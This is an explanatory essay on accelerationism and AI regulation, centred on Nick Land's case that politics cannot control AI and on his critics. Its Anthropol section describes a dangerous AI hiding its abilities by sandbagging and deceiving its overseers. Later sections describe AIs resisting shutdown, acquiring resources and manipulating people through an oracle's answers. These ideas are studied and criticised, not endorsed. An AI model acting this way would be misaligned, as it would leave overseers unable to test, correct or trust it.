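# Accelerationism and AI Regulation: Nick Land, Effective Accelerationism, Peter Thiel and Their Critics

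## What accelerationism is and what AI regulation consists of

Accelerationism is a family of views about technology and capitalism. Accelerationists think that technological and market change should speed up or that nobody can stop it, and that most attempts to restrain it are harmful or futile. The idea took shape among Marxists and French philosophers, moved to an English philosophy department in the 1990s, and since 2022 has gained a following among engineers and investors in Silicon Valley, who apply it mainly to artificial intelligence (AI). AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that bind companies that build, sell and use AI systems. Most of these rules are recent, and the first comprehensive AI law was passed by the European Union in 2024. Present-day accelerationists mostly oppose AI regulation.

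The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk people should accept for faster progress and who has the right to decide. It is also about facts, such as whether one country's rules achieve anything while a rival builds AI without them.

### The word

An "Accelerationist" appears in *Lord of Light*, a 1967 science-fiction novel by the American writer Roger Zelazny. The crew of a spaceship from Earth have used advanced technology to set themselves up as Hindu gods over the people of a colonised planet, and most of them want to keep it that way. One of them, Sam, is an Accelerationist, which means he wants to spread scientific knowledge to everyone, as Danny Yee (2001) explains in a review also titled *Lord of Light*. In the novel, the term has nothing to do with capitalism.

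The philosophical sense of the word comes from Benjamin Noys, a critical theorist at the University of Chichester, who meant it as a criticism. In a 2008 blog post titled *Accelerationism*, Noys wrote that he had coined the term, "unless someone out there proposed it" without his knowledge. He applied it to radicals who reasoned that if capitalism generates the forces that will dissolve it, they should push capitalism further, "the worse the better". Noys wrote that this idea made him nervous. He preferred the German critic Walter Benjamin's suggestion that revolutions may be less like a locomotive than like the passengers grabbing the emergency brake. Noys then used the word to criticize several French philosophers of the 1970s in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, and other writers took it up.

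Sources disagree about the origin of the word. *Accelerated Times?*, a University of Chichester submission on the influence of Noys's research, dates the coinage to 2010 and cites in support a *Guardian* article in which Andy Beckett wrote that Noys had "borrowed" the word. The blog post shows that Noys was already using it in 2008. It also suggests that if the word did come from Zelazny, Noys didn't know that.

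### From Marx to "accelerate the process"

The idea is much older than the name. In January 1848, shortly after Britain had repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, Karl Marx addressed the Democratic Association of Brussels on free trade. Most of the speech, *On the Question of Free Trade*, attacks the free-traders. They had promised workers cheap bread, and Marx answered that cheap bread would let manufacturers pay lower wages. He also argued that growth would not help the workers, because machines would replace them. Manchester had 1,088 cotton spinners in 36 factories in 1829 and only 448 in 1841, and the 448 tended 53,353 more spindles than the 1,088 had.

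Then, in the last paragraph, Marx announced that he was voting for free trade. He reasoned that protective tariffs preserve the existing order, whereas free trade drives the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme and so "hastens the social revolution". Nick Land, the English philosopher who did most to turn accelerationism into a doctrine, calls this passage Marx's "accelerationist fragment" in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). The label suits the paragraph better than the speech as a whole, since Marx thought that unrestrained competition ruined people and welcomed the speed only because he expected it to end in revolution.

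In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari reopened the question of which path is revolutionary. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, but Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether it was better to go further in the market's own direction. They took from Friedrich Nietzsche the phrase "accelerate the process", which later accelerationists repeat.

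Deleuze and Guattari argued that the market loosens people and things from fixed places, customs and meanings, a process they called *deterritorialization*. Food and sex, for example, were once governed by religion and kinship but become goods for sale. They also described an opposite process, *reterritorialization*, in which capitalism ties things down again, often to something old. Alex Williams, a British theorist on the left, gives the example of Thatcher and Reagan, who combined deregulation with an appeal to Victorian family values. In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) reads Deleuze and Guattari as ultimately advising careful acceleration, to avoid total destruction. Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, adopted the idea of acceleration without this caution.

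Other French writers went further than Deleuze and Guattari at the time. Noys picks Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974) as "the book of accelerationism". It contains the notorious claim that English industrial workers enjoyed what the mines and factories did to them.

### Feedback

Accelerationists like Land argue in terms of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Its main idea is feedback, in which the result of a process affects the process itself.

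A thermostat is the usual example of negative feedback. If it is set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on when the room cools to 18 and off when the room passes 20. Every departure from the set point triggers a change in the opposite direction, so the temperature stays close to 20. Land also mentions the governor on a steam engine, which cuts the steam supply when the engine runs too fast.

In positive feedback, a change causes further change in the same direction. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, the microphone picks up the louder hum, and within a second or so a howl fills the room. If each round multiplies a disturbance by 1.5, a disturbance of size 1 grows to about 58 after ten rounds, whereas with a factor of 0.5 it shrinks to about 0.001.

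Land thinks modern history is a runaway process of this second kind. Commerce pays for industry, industry produces more to sell, and the cycle has no aim outside itself: "It grows in order to grow." He equates negative feedback with what Deleuze and Guattari call territorialization, and positive feedback with deterritorialization. On this view, laws and public institutions act like thermostats, and AI regulators are trying to add the same kind of control to AI development. The picture understandably appeals to people in the AI industry, where a company sells access to a model, spends the income on chips, trains a better model on them and sells more access.

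But the analogy leaves out the limits that real runaway processes run into. Audio feedback stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches full power, and a fire dies when it has burned its fuel. So the analogy can't show on its own that capitalism or AI will escape control. That depends on which limits the loop meets and whether governments can impose one.

### The strands

People who use the word today mean quite different things by it, and the differences matter most on the subject of the state.

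| Strand | Main figures | What should speed up | Attitude to state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left accelerationism | Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, from 2013 | Technology, once free of the profit motive | Wants planning and collective control |
| Land's accelerationism | Nick Land, from the 1990s | Capitalism itself, wherever it leads | Expects politics to fail as a brake |
| Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | Guillaume Verdon, under the alias "Beff Jezos", and others, from 2022 | Technology in general and AI above all | Wants as little as possible |
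| Defensive acceleration (d/acc) | Vitalik Buterin, from 2023 | Technologies that protect people, ahead of those that endanger them | Accepts some limits, distrusts concentrated power |
| Militant accelerationism | Neo-Nazi groups and lone attackers, from the 2010s | The collapse of society, through violence | Wants to destroy the existing state |

Noys's criticism helped to provoke left accelerationism. Srnicek and Williams adopted his hostile label in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back, with firms fighting patent wars and releasing slightly better gadgets while the three-hour working day that the economist John Maynard Keynes had forecast in 1930 never arrived. They proposed taking over the existing infrastructure of finance, production and logistics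 and using it for common ends, with economic planning. They pointed to Cybersyn, a project of Chile's socialist government in the early 1970s that used telex machines to link factories to a central computer. They conceded that Cybersyn and similar Soviet experiments had failed, but blamed the political and technical constraints of the time.

Williams and Srnicek argue that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". In their view, capitalism moves fast within limits that never shift, while real acceleration would include a choice of direction. Land replied that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is artificial. He argued that whatever can keep feeding acceleration will turn out to be capital, so a left-wing version is impossible. If "capital" means anything that accelerates, his conclusion is true by definition and doesn't show whether a planned economy could innovate.

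Later events have weakened the left's other claim. Consumer gadgets were reasonable evidence when Williams wrote that the engine Land admired had "run dry", but the AI systems of the following decade came largely out of private companies competing for profit. That undercuts his complaint about pace more than his complaint about direction. Left accelerationism itself has mostly dissolved. Land and Noys agree on little else, but Land thought by 2017 that it had gone back to being ordinary socialism, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds that what remains of it takes "more sober and restrained forms".

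The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) combines accelerationism with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about AI. Unlike Land, who promises humans nothing, effective accelerationists tell a hopeful story in which technology carries consciousness out into the universe. Noys regards e/acc as a mix of Land's ideas and science fiction that converges with the interests of corporations.

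Defensive acceleration is a partial dissent from this optimism. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, agrees that technology has mostly been good for people, but thinks the order in which technologies are developed matters greatly. Better vaccines and computer security, for example, protect people without giving anyone a new weapon.

Militant accelerationism is a white-supremacist doctrine. Its followers believe that modern society is beyond repair, and they use murder and sabotage to hasten its collapse in the hope of building a white state in its place. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 used the word "accelerationism" in a heading of his manifesto. The word may have reached such groups through neoreaction, the anti-democratic internet current in which Land took part, and some scholars consider militant accelerationism otherwise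 unrelated to other forms of accelerationism. Noys connects them more closely, counting both the attackers and e/acc as signs that right-wing accelerationism persists. Militant accelerationism has no part in the argument over AI rules.

### The people

Most of the accelerationist, or near-accelerationist, case against controlling AI comes from Land, Verdon, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel. They do not form a school, and they disagree about many things, including whether technology is currently moving fast.

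Verdon is a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. He posted anonymously as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* revealed his identity in December 2023. Andreessen, a co-author of the early web browser Mosaic, runs the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 lists Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints", along with Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded Italian Futurism, an art movement that celebrated speed and machines. Noys had for years compared accelerationism to Futurism as a warning, since Futurism had a proto-fascist side. Buterin published his d/acc essay a month after the manifesto, in response to it.

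Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, fits least well with the others. He has long complained that technological progress has slowed down, and his connection to them is political. Early in his long essay against democracy, *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), Land quotes Thiel's 2009 statement that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Thiel's investment fund also backed a company founded by Curtis Yarvin, the blogger whose anti-democratic ideas the essay takes up.

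### The tools of AI regulation

"Regulation" covers measures that weigh on developers very differently. Some, such as liability, cost a company little until something goes wrong. Others, such as licensing, can keep a product off the market before it has harmed anyone, and the accelerationist complaint about lost time bears hardest on these. Governments often combine several in one law. The main ones are these:

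- Disclosure duties make companies tell the public or their users something about an AI system. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, people who chat with a machine must learn that it is one, unless this is obvious.
- Incident reporting makes companies tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. A California law of 2025 gives developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.
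- Testing before release obliges a developer to look for dangers before the public gets access. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to carry out a security assessment before they launch a public chatbot that could sway opinion.
- Licensing forbids a product until an official body has approved it. In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration to sell AI software that detects disease in medical scans.
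- Liability lets people who suffer harm claim compensation. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends to software, AI included, the rule that a manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless.
- Computation thresholds decide which models a rule applies to, by the number of arithmetic operations a developer used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer, above 10^25 operations.
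- Bans rule out particular uses altogether. Since February 2025 the European Union has prohibited "social scoring", in which an AI system rates people by their behaviour or character and the rating leads to unjustified treatment.
- International agreements commit several governments to common rules. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024; it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it leaves out national defence.

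## Nick Land on why politics cannot hold back AI

Nick Land expects tools like these to fail because he thinks AI and capitalism are a single process that no government can steer. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a short conference address, he said the question in the title had guided his work for twenty years. "Teleological identity" means having the same end, so he was asking whether capitalism and AI are heading for the same place. He had noticed some people moving from building intelligent machines to working out how to protect humans from them, which reminded him of the old argument over whether governments should control markets. If the two arguments are really one, regulating AI is as large a task as bringing capitalism itself under control.

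Land was born in 1962 and began teaching at Warwick in 1987. In 1995 he and the cyberfeminist theorist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. The group mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and rave music, and used a good deal of amphetamine. Land left the university at the end of the 1990s after a breakdown and later moved to Shanghai, where he wrote about the city and blogged about politics. In *The No-Human Future*, Vincent Lê (2026) attributes all of Land's changes of position to a single motive, the wish to attack human self-importance. According to Lê, the young Land hoped a revolt against capitalism would do this, but by 1993 he had begun to think capitalism's machines would do it better.

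### Politics as police work

Land's *Meltdown* (1994) describes modern history as a process escaping human control. In his account, trade, navigation and calculation began to reinforce one another in the Renaissance, the cycle broke down one social order after another, and markets eventually began to manufacture intelligence. Land sees politics as the losing side's attempt to resist this process. He calls it "anti-cyberian police activity" and uses "Human Security System" for everything that carries it out, from governments to inherited traditions.

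Land's "Turing cops" come from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), in which an international police force watches for AIs that try to become more intelligent than the law allows. Land expects AI to arrive as somebody's property, with built-in safety rules like those of the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thinks it will have to be cunning from the start because the police will already be waiting.

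Much of *Meltdown* is closer to science fiction than to argument, but Land gives two reasons for thinking that the police will lose. One is the kind of AI involved. Many AI programs of the time were expert systems, which follow rules that programmers write in advance. Land expected the breakthrough to come from connectionism, the approach behind neural networks, in which a system learns for itself and nobody knows beforehand what it will be able to do. That was a good guess, since today's leading models are neural networks, and developers test them after training partly because they cannot predict all their abilities.

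The other reason is competition. Land divides societies into "hot" cultures, which innovate, and "cold" ones, which preserve themselves, and claims that the hot ones always win. He puts human beings as such on the cold side, as "a problem, drag" for capital. His evidence is a list of historical failures, including Napoleon's trade blockade of Britain, the Third Reich and the Soviet bloc. This is weak evidence because, although commerce helped to pay for the armies that defeated Napoleon and Hitler, those armies belonged to states, and the states that beat Hitler planned their war economies in great detail.

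### Capital as an explosion

Land makes the same argument in economic terms in his later essays. In *Teleoplexy* (2014) he defines acceleration as the way capital accumulates over time, and he borrows the idea of roundabout production from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. For example, a fisherman who spends a week knotting a net catches nothing that week but far more afterwards. Saving and making technology are thus part of the same act, and if the extra fish pay for a boat and the boat pays for bigger nets, the process feeds itself. Land concludes that technology and economics are hardly separate under capitalism, and he uses the word "techonomic" for both.

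Land calls a self-feeding process an explosion, and he predicts that modern societies will be occupied above all with trying to control one. He regards governance and regulation as names for that effort. He thinks the controllers always seem to come first because people with a stake in the existing order can defend it, while nobody speaks for a change that has yet to happen. Land would therefore object that people who open a debate about AI by asking what kind of future we want have already assumed the point in dispute, that the future is ours to choose.

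"Teleoplexy" is Land's own word for the way such a process turns means into ends. People make tools to serve their ends, but once investment goes wherever it earns most, making more productive tools becomes the end and people become a means to it. Land regards this as a form of intelligence. Prices already condense a great deal of information, and financial markets continually recalculate what assets will be worth. He imagines these calculations directing money into automation and then into machines that improve themselves, until the market becomes the superintelligence that AI researchers worry about. Legal owners would still sign the papers, but Land thinks the legal idea of ownership already hides how little they decide. This is what he meant when he wrote in 2017 that mankind is the "temporary host" of capitalism and not its master.

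*Teleoplexy* is more cautious than Land's reputation suggests. Readers usually take him to have shown that control is impossible, but he admits that explosions very rarely last, and that states, corporations and intelligence agencies could alter the process. He also allows that on some paths they might abort it, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe for humans.

### The time left to decide

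Land's most original argument against regulation is that political decisions take too long, and he makes it most clearly in his 2017 introduction to accelerationism. A society needs time to notice a change, argue about it, pass a law and enforce it. Positive feedback shortens the time available by bringing each change sooner than the last, though people tend to assume they will always have as much as before. At some point changes arrive faster than decisions, and every decision then concerns a situation that has already passed. Land thought that institutions had more or less reached this point: "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." He expects people to demand action just when it has become useless, because further discussion only uses up more time.

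The European Union's AI Act partly supports Land's argument. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators had to catch up. But they did, and the version that became law in 2024 contains rules for general-purpose models.

The argument also assumes that each new change needs a new decision. Legislators can decide in advance, for example by attaching duties to any model above a certain computation threshold, and a standing agency can act without waiting for another law. Whether such measures give officials enough time depends on how fast AI develops compared with how fast they can react. Land asserts that the time to react is shrinking, but he measures neither speed. A widespread feeling of being rushed isn't good evidence for his claim either.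 David Cunningham, in *A Marxist Heresy*, cites the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, for whom acceleration has been the basic experience of history for as long as people have thought of themselves as modern. If so, legislators have felt rushed for a couple of centuries and have often legislated well anyway.

### Democracy as a brake

In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), Land argues that democracy destroys the long-term investment that technical progress depends on. He takes the core of the argument from the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. In this account, a hereditary king treats his country as property, so he has a reason to maintain its value. An elected politician holds power for only a few years and has a reason to empty the treasury, because whatever he leaves may go to his opponents. He also wins no elections with improvements that take thirty years to pay off. Land equates civilisation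 with patience and concludes that democracy is nearly the exact opposite of civilisation.

He looks to Curtis Yarvin for an alternative. Yarvin would turn the state into a company, with shareholders electing a board and the board appointing a manager. Residents would be customers who could leave but not vote, an arrangement Land sums up as "No voice, free exit". Yarvin names Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai as the nearest modern examples. The scheme depends heavily on residents being able to leave, but they can do so only if another country will admit them, and people who are old, poor or tied to a family often cannot go.

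Hoppe's argument also fits AI awkwardly. If voters and politicians care only about the present, they should welcome profitable AI products and ignore a danger that may be decades away, so democracy would speed AI up. Rules that sacrifice present benefits to prevent a distant disaster require the patience that Land says democracies lack.

The essay is also racist. Land discusses at length a 2012 article by the journalist John Derbyshire, who advised his children to fear black people. Land finds some of Derbyshire's wording gratuitously uncivil and relays the objection that group averages are a poor substitute for knowing the individual. But he accepts Derbyshire's statistics about racial groups and presents them as hard science that polite society refuses to hear. This is scientific racism, which passes off racial prejudice as biology. Differences between groups in test scores or crime rates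 do not show a biological cause, and most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them. Land also openly rejects equality as a political aim. He calls rights to welfare and similar support "spurious" and describes faith in democracy as a religious creed.

Some admirers have suggested that Land did not mean what he said, and a commenter under e-flux's *Live blog* (2016) of a summer school where he spoke considered his flirtation with far-right ideas a tactic for influencing the far right from within. His later statements make this hard to believe. In an interview with Monica Sobchak (2025), published as *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, he called himself a "demographic-reconstruction alarmist" and said that liberal societies can absorb newcomers only within limits. Someone could accept Land's account of capital and reject these views,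 but his case against democracy is harder to separate from them, since he starts from the view that the politically active masses are an irrational mob.

### Anthropol

Land dealt with AI oversight most directly in an eight-part course in 2015 about "Anthropol", an imaginary global bureau that protects human interests against AI. The New Centre, the online school that ran the course, said in its description that Anthropol was another name for Gibson's Turing cops. It named two real organisations as prototypes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, but said they had only a hint of the authority that a real Anthropol might want. It also invited students who found killer robots ridiculous to ask instead why everyone kept hearing about them.

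Only the school's subscribers can access the recordings. The fullest public account is bbnotes' *Anthropol*, a third-party summary, so its wording may differ from Land's. The e-flux live blog is a second source for part of the material, since it covers a talk on the same subject that Land gave in New York in July 2016. Three difficulties for the bureau stand out.

Land argues that a dangerous AI would have a reason to hide its abilities. Military analysts already assume that an enemy disguises its strength, but an AI's skill at disguise would grow along with the intelligence that makes it dangerous. An AI about to improve itself explosively might do best to look incapable of it. Land adds that Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, has always measured intelligence by successful deception. AI safety researchers share the worry and call deliberate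 underperformance in tests "sandbagging". The argument is strong against relying on behavioural tests alone, but weaker against rules based on things a model cannot easily fake, such as the number of chips its developer used.

**Acting before the evidence.** If a superintelligent AI would defeat any human response, Anthropol has to stop it before it exists. In the New York talk, Land said, "Only a nonevent counts as a win." But if the bureau succeeds, nobody can prove that the projects it cancelled would have been dangerous. It also always has a reason to intervene earlier, so its officials could justify almost any control over research. That should worry people who want AI regulation as much as those who don't. The problem is worst if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one leap. If lesser accidents come first, regulators can learn from them, which is the purpose of incident reporting.

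According to the notes, Land argued that American safety rules achieve nothing if they slow American developers even slightly while Chinese competitors ignore such rules. In his view, military rivalry makes this worse, because any army able to build better autonomous weapons has an overwhelming reason to do so. He thought the United Nations had shown the limits of world government once nuclear weapons spread beyond a single power. The live blog doesn't mention this argument, so it rests on the notes, though it agrees with what he wrote elsewhere about competition. His main example was China, which he reportedly treated as a country where Western objections to AI and genetic engineering carry little weight. That example now looks weak. In 2019 a Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, and in 2023 China's security assessments for chatbots came into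 force. These cases show that China is willing to regulate, though they cannot settle how much rivalry weakens AI rules in general.

Land sees no technical solution either. He doubts that engineers could give a superintelligence whatever aims they like, because he rejects the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

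### What Land wants

In the 1990s Land clearly wanted the future he predicted. *Meltdown* is written from the insurgents' side, the Turing cops get shot, and the sentence "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" reads more like a slogan than a warning. By 2017 he was describing a kind of accelerationism whose response to calls for action is laughter. In 2025 he told Sobchak that acceleration "isn't progress" but closer to entropy, and he declined to call himself an optimist or a pessimist. His forecast has hardly changed in thirty years, but he now presents it with much less excitement.

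It is less clear whether Land has a policy. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he said in the same interview. He added that the only agency left to people is "alignment", by which he meant cooperating with events. AI researchers use the word to mean making a system follow human intentions. Land's advice doesn't tell a legislator whether to vote for a licensing bill, since passing the bill and defeating it would both be part of the process.

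Elsewhere he clearly prefers a world of many competing states that people can leave, which fits the title of a 2017 interview by Marko Bauer and Andrej Tomažin, *'The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation'*. States in such a world would find it even harder to agree on limits to AI. The notes on the last Anthropol session come nearest to a proposal. Land and his students discussed treating AIs as parties to contracts, with legal rights and perhaps representation at the United Nations. An AI that profits from a commercial network would have an interest in upholding its rules, much as some people had hoped that joining international trade bodies would give China a stake in them. This would be ambitious regulation, because somebody would have to enforce the contracts, and seating AIs at the United Nations would take worldwide agreement of a kind that Land considers out of reach.

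His views on immigration raise a similar problem. Land told Sobchak that migration has become a political tool for transforming liberal societies. If governments can deliberately transform whole societies, it is odd that they would be unable to control only technology.

### Who is steering?

Lê mainly criticizes the people who now use Land's word "accelerationism". He thinks the white-supremacist terrorists and the Silicon Valley accelerationists have both misunderstood it. Marc Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us", but Land's philosophy, as Lê reads it, celebrates human extinction.

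If nobody can steer the process, it will benefit people only by luck, and if somebody can steer it towards human welfare, then control is possible and the question is who should exercise it. An effective accelerationist can answer that markets serve their customers without anyone in charge, and that the customers are human. Land would reply that this holds only while capital needs human workers and buyers. Both sides would then have to argue about how far automation will go.

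Other critics doubt that capital runs itself. Benjamin Noys, as Joshua Johnson (2013) summarises him in *Dark Trajectories*, objects that Land treats the logic of neoliberalism, one economic doctrine, as if it were nature, and reduces everyone who might change it to a cog. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article in a Vilnius University journal, accepts that Land follows real tendencies in capitalism but finds good reason to doubt that capital has broken away from human subjects. It also raises the climate crisis as an objection to his vision of a technological singularity, since a process that destroys the conditions it depends on may never reach one. A columnist for Spike Art Magazine believes that the takeover Land describes has in a sense arrived, as a dull erosion of thinking skills and of protection for workers. On that reading, legislators are responsible for at least part of it,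 because labour protection is a matter of law.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Land's own early work. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes *The Thirst for Annihilation*, Land's book on the French writer Georges Bataille, where he wrote that capitalism had never existed as a finished system because political intervention had always restrained it. His later answer, according to the Anthropol notes, is that people who look for a human face behind the economy are mistaken about where the agency is. No trader sets the price of oil, and a corporation outlives its chief executive. That is a fair point against conspiracy theories. It doesn't follow that large numbers of people are equally powerless when they act together through a law or a treaty, as they do in regulation.

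Other critics defend the role of reasoned argument. The philosopher Ray Brassier, who co-edited Land's collected writings, argued that people should ask whether an accelerationist politics is coherent before asking whether it is feasible, as Xenogothic (2021) reports. There is reason to think it is not coherent. If humans are only hosts, urging them to accelerate is as pointless as urging them to slow down, and if urging does make a difference, urging them to slow down might work too. Epoch Magazine considers the consequences for democracy, since Land rejects the modern assumption that people build their institutions and that the future stays open to dispute among them. The philosopher Reza Negarestani (2025), in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, more bluntly accuses Land of making his position immune to reasons.

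Land can answer Brassier's question without giving up much. He can say that individuals do choose, but that competition selects among their choices, so firms and countries that slow down lose to those that don't. This is his best position, but it is an empirical claim that evidence could support or undermine, and it no longer makes the outcome sound inevitable.

### Testing the claim of inevitability

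*Meltdown* contains one prediction with dates. Land lists the thresholds of modern history as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them halve each time, from 256 years down to one, so the dates get closer and closer to 2012 but would never pass it. Humanity survived 2012, the year Land published *The Dark Enlightenment*. If the dates are part of the fiction, as his defenders may reasonably say, *Meltdown* offers no forecast that anyone could check.

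Land's later essays contain no dates, and they make any setback easy to explain away. When a government slows something down, Land can count this as another temporary compensation, with no limit on how long it can last. He wrote in *Teleoplexy* that accelerationists should follow the evidence whether it confirms or disconfirms their expectation, but he didn't specify what would disconfirm it.

Some observations should clearly count against Land's argument. The feedback loop might weaken if, for instance, shortages of chips, electricity or useful data made each further gain in AI cost more than it earned. That would count against runaway growth but leave open whether politics can control AI. A more direct test would be a binding limit on AI that the leading countries kept for ten or twenty years, even though developers could have made money by breaking it, and without any country that ignored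 it pulling ahead. Rapid progress in AI since 2022 does not test whether politics can hold it back, because governments have mostly not tried to stop it.

Land's history of capitalism offers a partial test of his claim that politics cannot hold back AI. In *Meltdown* he says that the market escaped its owners' control in the late nineteenth century, that states reacted by taking charge of their economies, and that these arrangements fell into irreversible crisis only in the 1980s. By his own account, politics held the process back for most of a century. He counts that as a defeat, but many people who now call for AI regulation would welcome a delay half as long.

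## Land's argument against tying AI to human values

A delay helps most if researchers can use it to learn how to keep AI serving human purposes. Much AI regulation is based on the assumption that they can and should do this, but Land denies both. He gave his reasons in short blog posts in the 2010s, some of which later appeared in the book *Xenosystems*. He mainly argues against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

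### Why a clever machine could want anything

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal as something an agent wants for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and thinking harder would make it better at counting without changing that goal.

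Bostrom responds to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is really good and want that instead. He argues that even if moral facts exist and move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. His claim concerns only which agents are possible, and he adds that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be very hard in practice.

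Bostrom's other thesis builds on papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008 about "basic AI drives", tendencies that Omohundro expected in any advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then stop calculating. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and better algorithms, which would help it calculate more digits, and to protect its goal, because it would stop calculating digits if someone gave it a different one. Humans might get in its way, and they are made of matter it could use. Bostrom concludes that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could be very dangerous.

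### Land's reply

Land accepts the drives but denies any real goals beyond them. In the post "Against Orthogonality", quoted by the blogger Malcolm Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he writes that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues from evolution that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. For example, parents love their children because loving parents left more descendants, and what began as a means of spreading genes became something people value for itself.

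Land argues that the drive toward greater intelligence is the most important one, since it helps with everything else. He expects a mind that uses its intelligence to make itself smarter to beat any mind that uses it for something else. He therefore thinks an AI tied to human values would be at a disadvantage and lose to one that wasn't. He answers the objection that this would doom humanity by saying that a frightening conclusion can still be true.

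Land also doubts that anyone could keep AI tied to human values. His example is contraception, which humans invented even though natural selection shaped them to spread their genes. AI safety researchers cite the same example, but as a warning that alignment is difficult.

Land calls unrestrained intelligence Pythia, after the priestess who delivered the oracles at Delphi. Safety researchers worry that even an oracle AI, which only answers questions, could use its answers to manipulate the outside world. Land retells this story in "Pythia Unbound" and sides with the machine.

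### Does usefulness for every goal make something a final goal?

Land ends his post "Will-to-Think" by inferring that, because whatever we want leads through Pythia, "what we really want, is Pythia". This mistakes a step toward our goals for the goal itself. Money helps with almost any plan, yet most people who want it still want it for something. Pollack uses the example of *Hamlet*: anyone who wants to read it must first learn to read, so learning to read becomes an intermediate goal. Reading the play is still the reason for learning.

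Land's remark about hypertrophy also weakens his argument. If a means can grow into a final value, then nature does produce final values, including love of one's children, which isn't on Omohundro's list of drives. Land could call such values unreal because of how they arose, but on his own account the love of intelligence arose in the same way.

Land also leaves out the drive to protect one's existing goals, which Bostrom considers in a sense more fundamental than survival. If the drives are as powerful as Land believes, a paperclip-making AI will resist any self-improvement that might change its goal of making paperclips. Bostrom also does not think more intelligence is always useful. It takes time and energy, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests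 part of its brain.

The distinction might take a very long time to show. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips and one whose only goal was intelligence would both begin by gathering energy, matter and computers. Their behavior would differ only once the first began turning those resources into paperclips. Until then, the difference would hardly matter to the people living alongside either one.

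### Gandhi and the pill

AI safety researchers often explain goal protection with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he judges the pill by the values he has now, and he doesn't want anyone to die, as someone probably would if he took it. An AI would resist changes to its goals for the same reason, so safety researchers fear that they could not correct a mistake in those goals later.

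In "Will-to-Think", Land complains that this story hinders thought, and he changes the pill. His version would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also alter his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't foresee how, because only someone who had taken the pill could follow the reasoning. Refusal now looks less admirable, since Gandhi would be shielding his opinions from his own better judgment. Land reduces the choice to whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. If Gandhi says yes, he needs reasons, and he must think to find them, so he depends on the thing he is declining. Land therefore calls refusal self-contradictory.

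The argument has some force, because ordinary thinking does change people's values. Someone who refused every unpredictable change of values would have to avoid both philosophy and parenthood. Reasoning led the philosopher Peter Singer to reject much of common morality. Bostrom points out that people decide to have a child expecting to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children at the time.

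But Gandhi has more than two choices. He could look for slower ways to become more intelligent, in steps small enough that he can check after each one whether he still agrees with his earlier self. He could also first try to work out what separates correcting his values from corrupting them. Either course relies on thinking, so he avoids the contradiction without taking the pill. It is also unclear why the pill would change his values. He has a reason to trust the new values if he would adopt them because he had understood something, but not if the change is a side effect. A drug that made him cleverer and crueller would also fit Land's description.

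The story also has only one person in it, but an AI that becomes more intelligent affects other people. Even if Gandhi ought to take the pill, his neighbours may reasonably want to know whether he'll turn violent, and regulators are in the neighbours' position.

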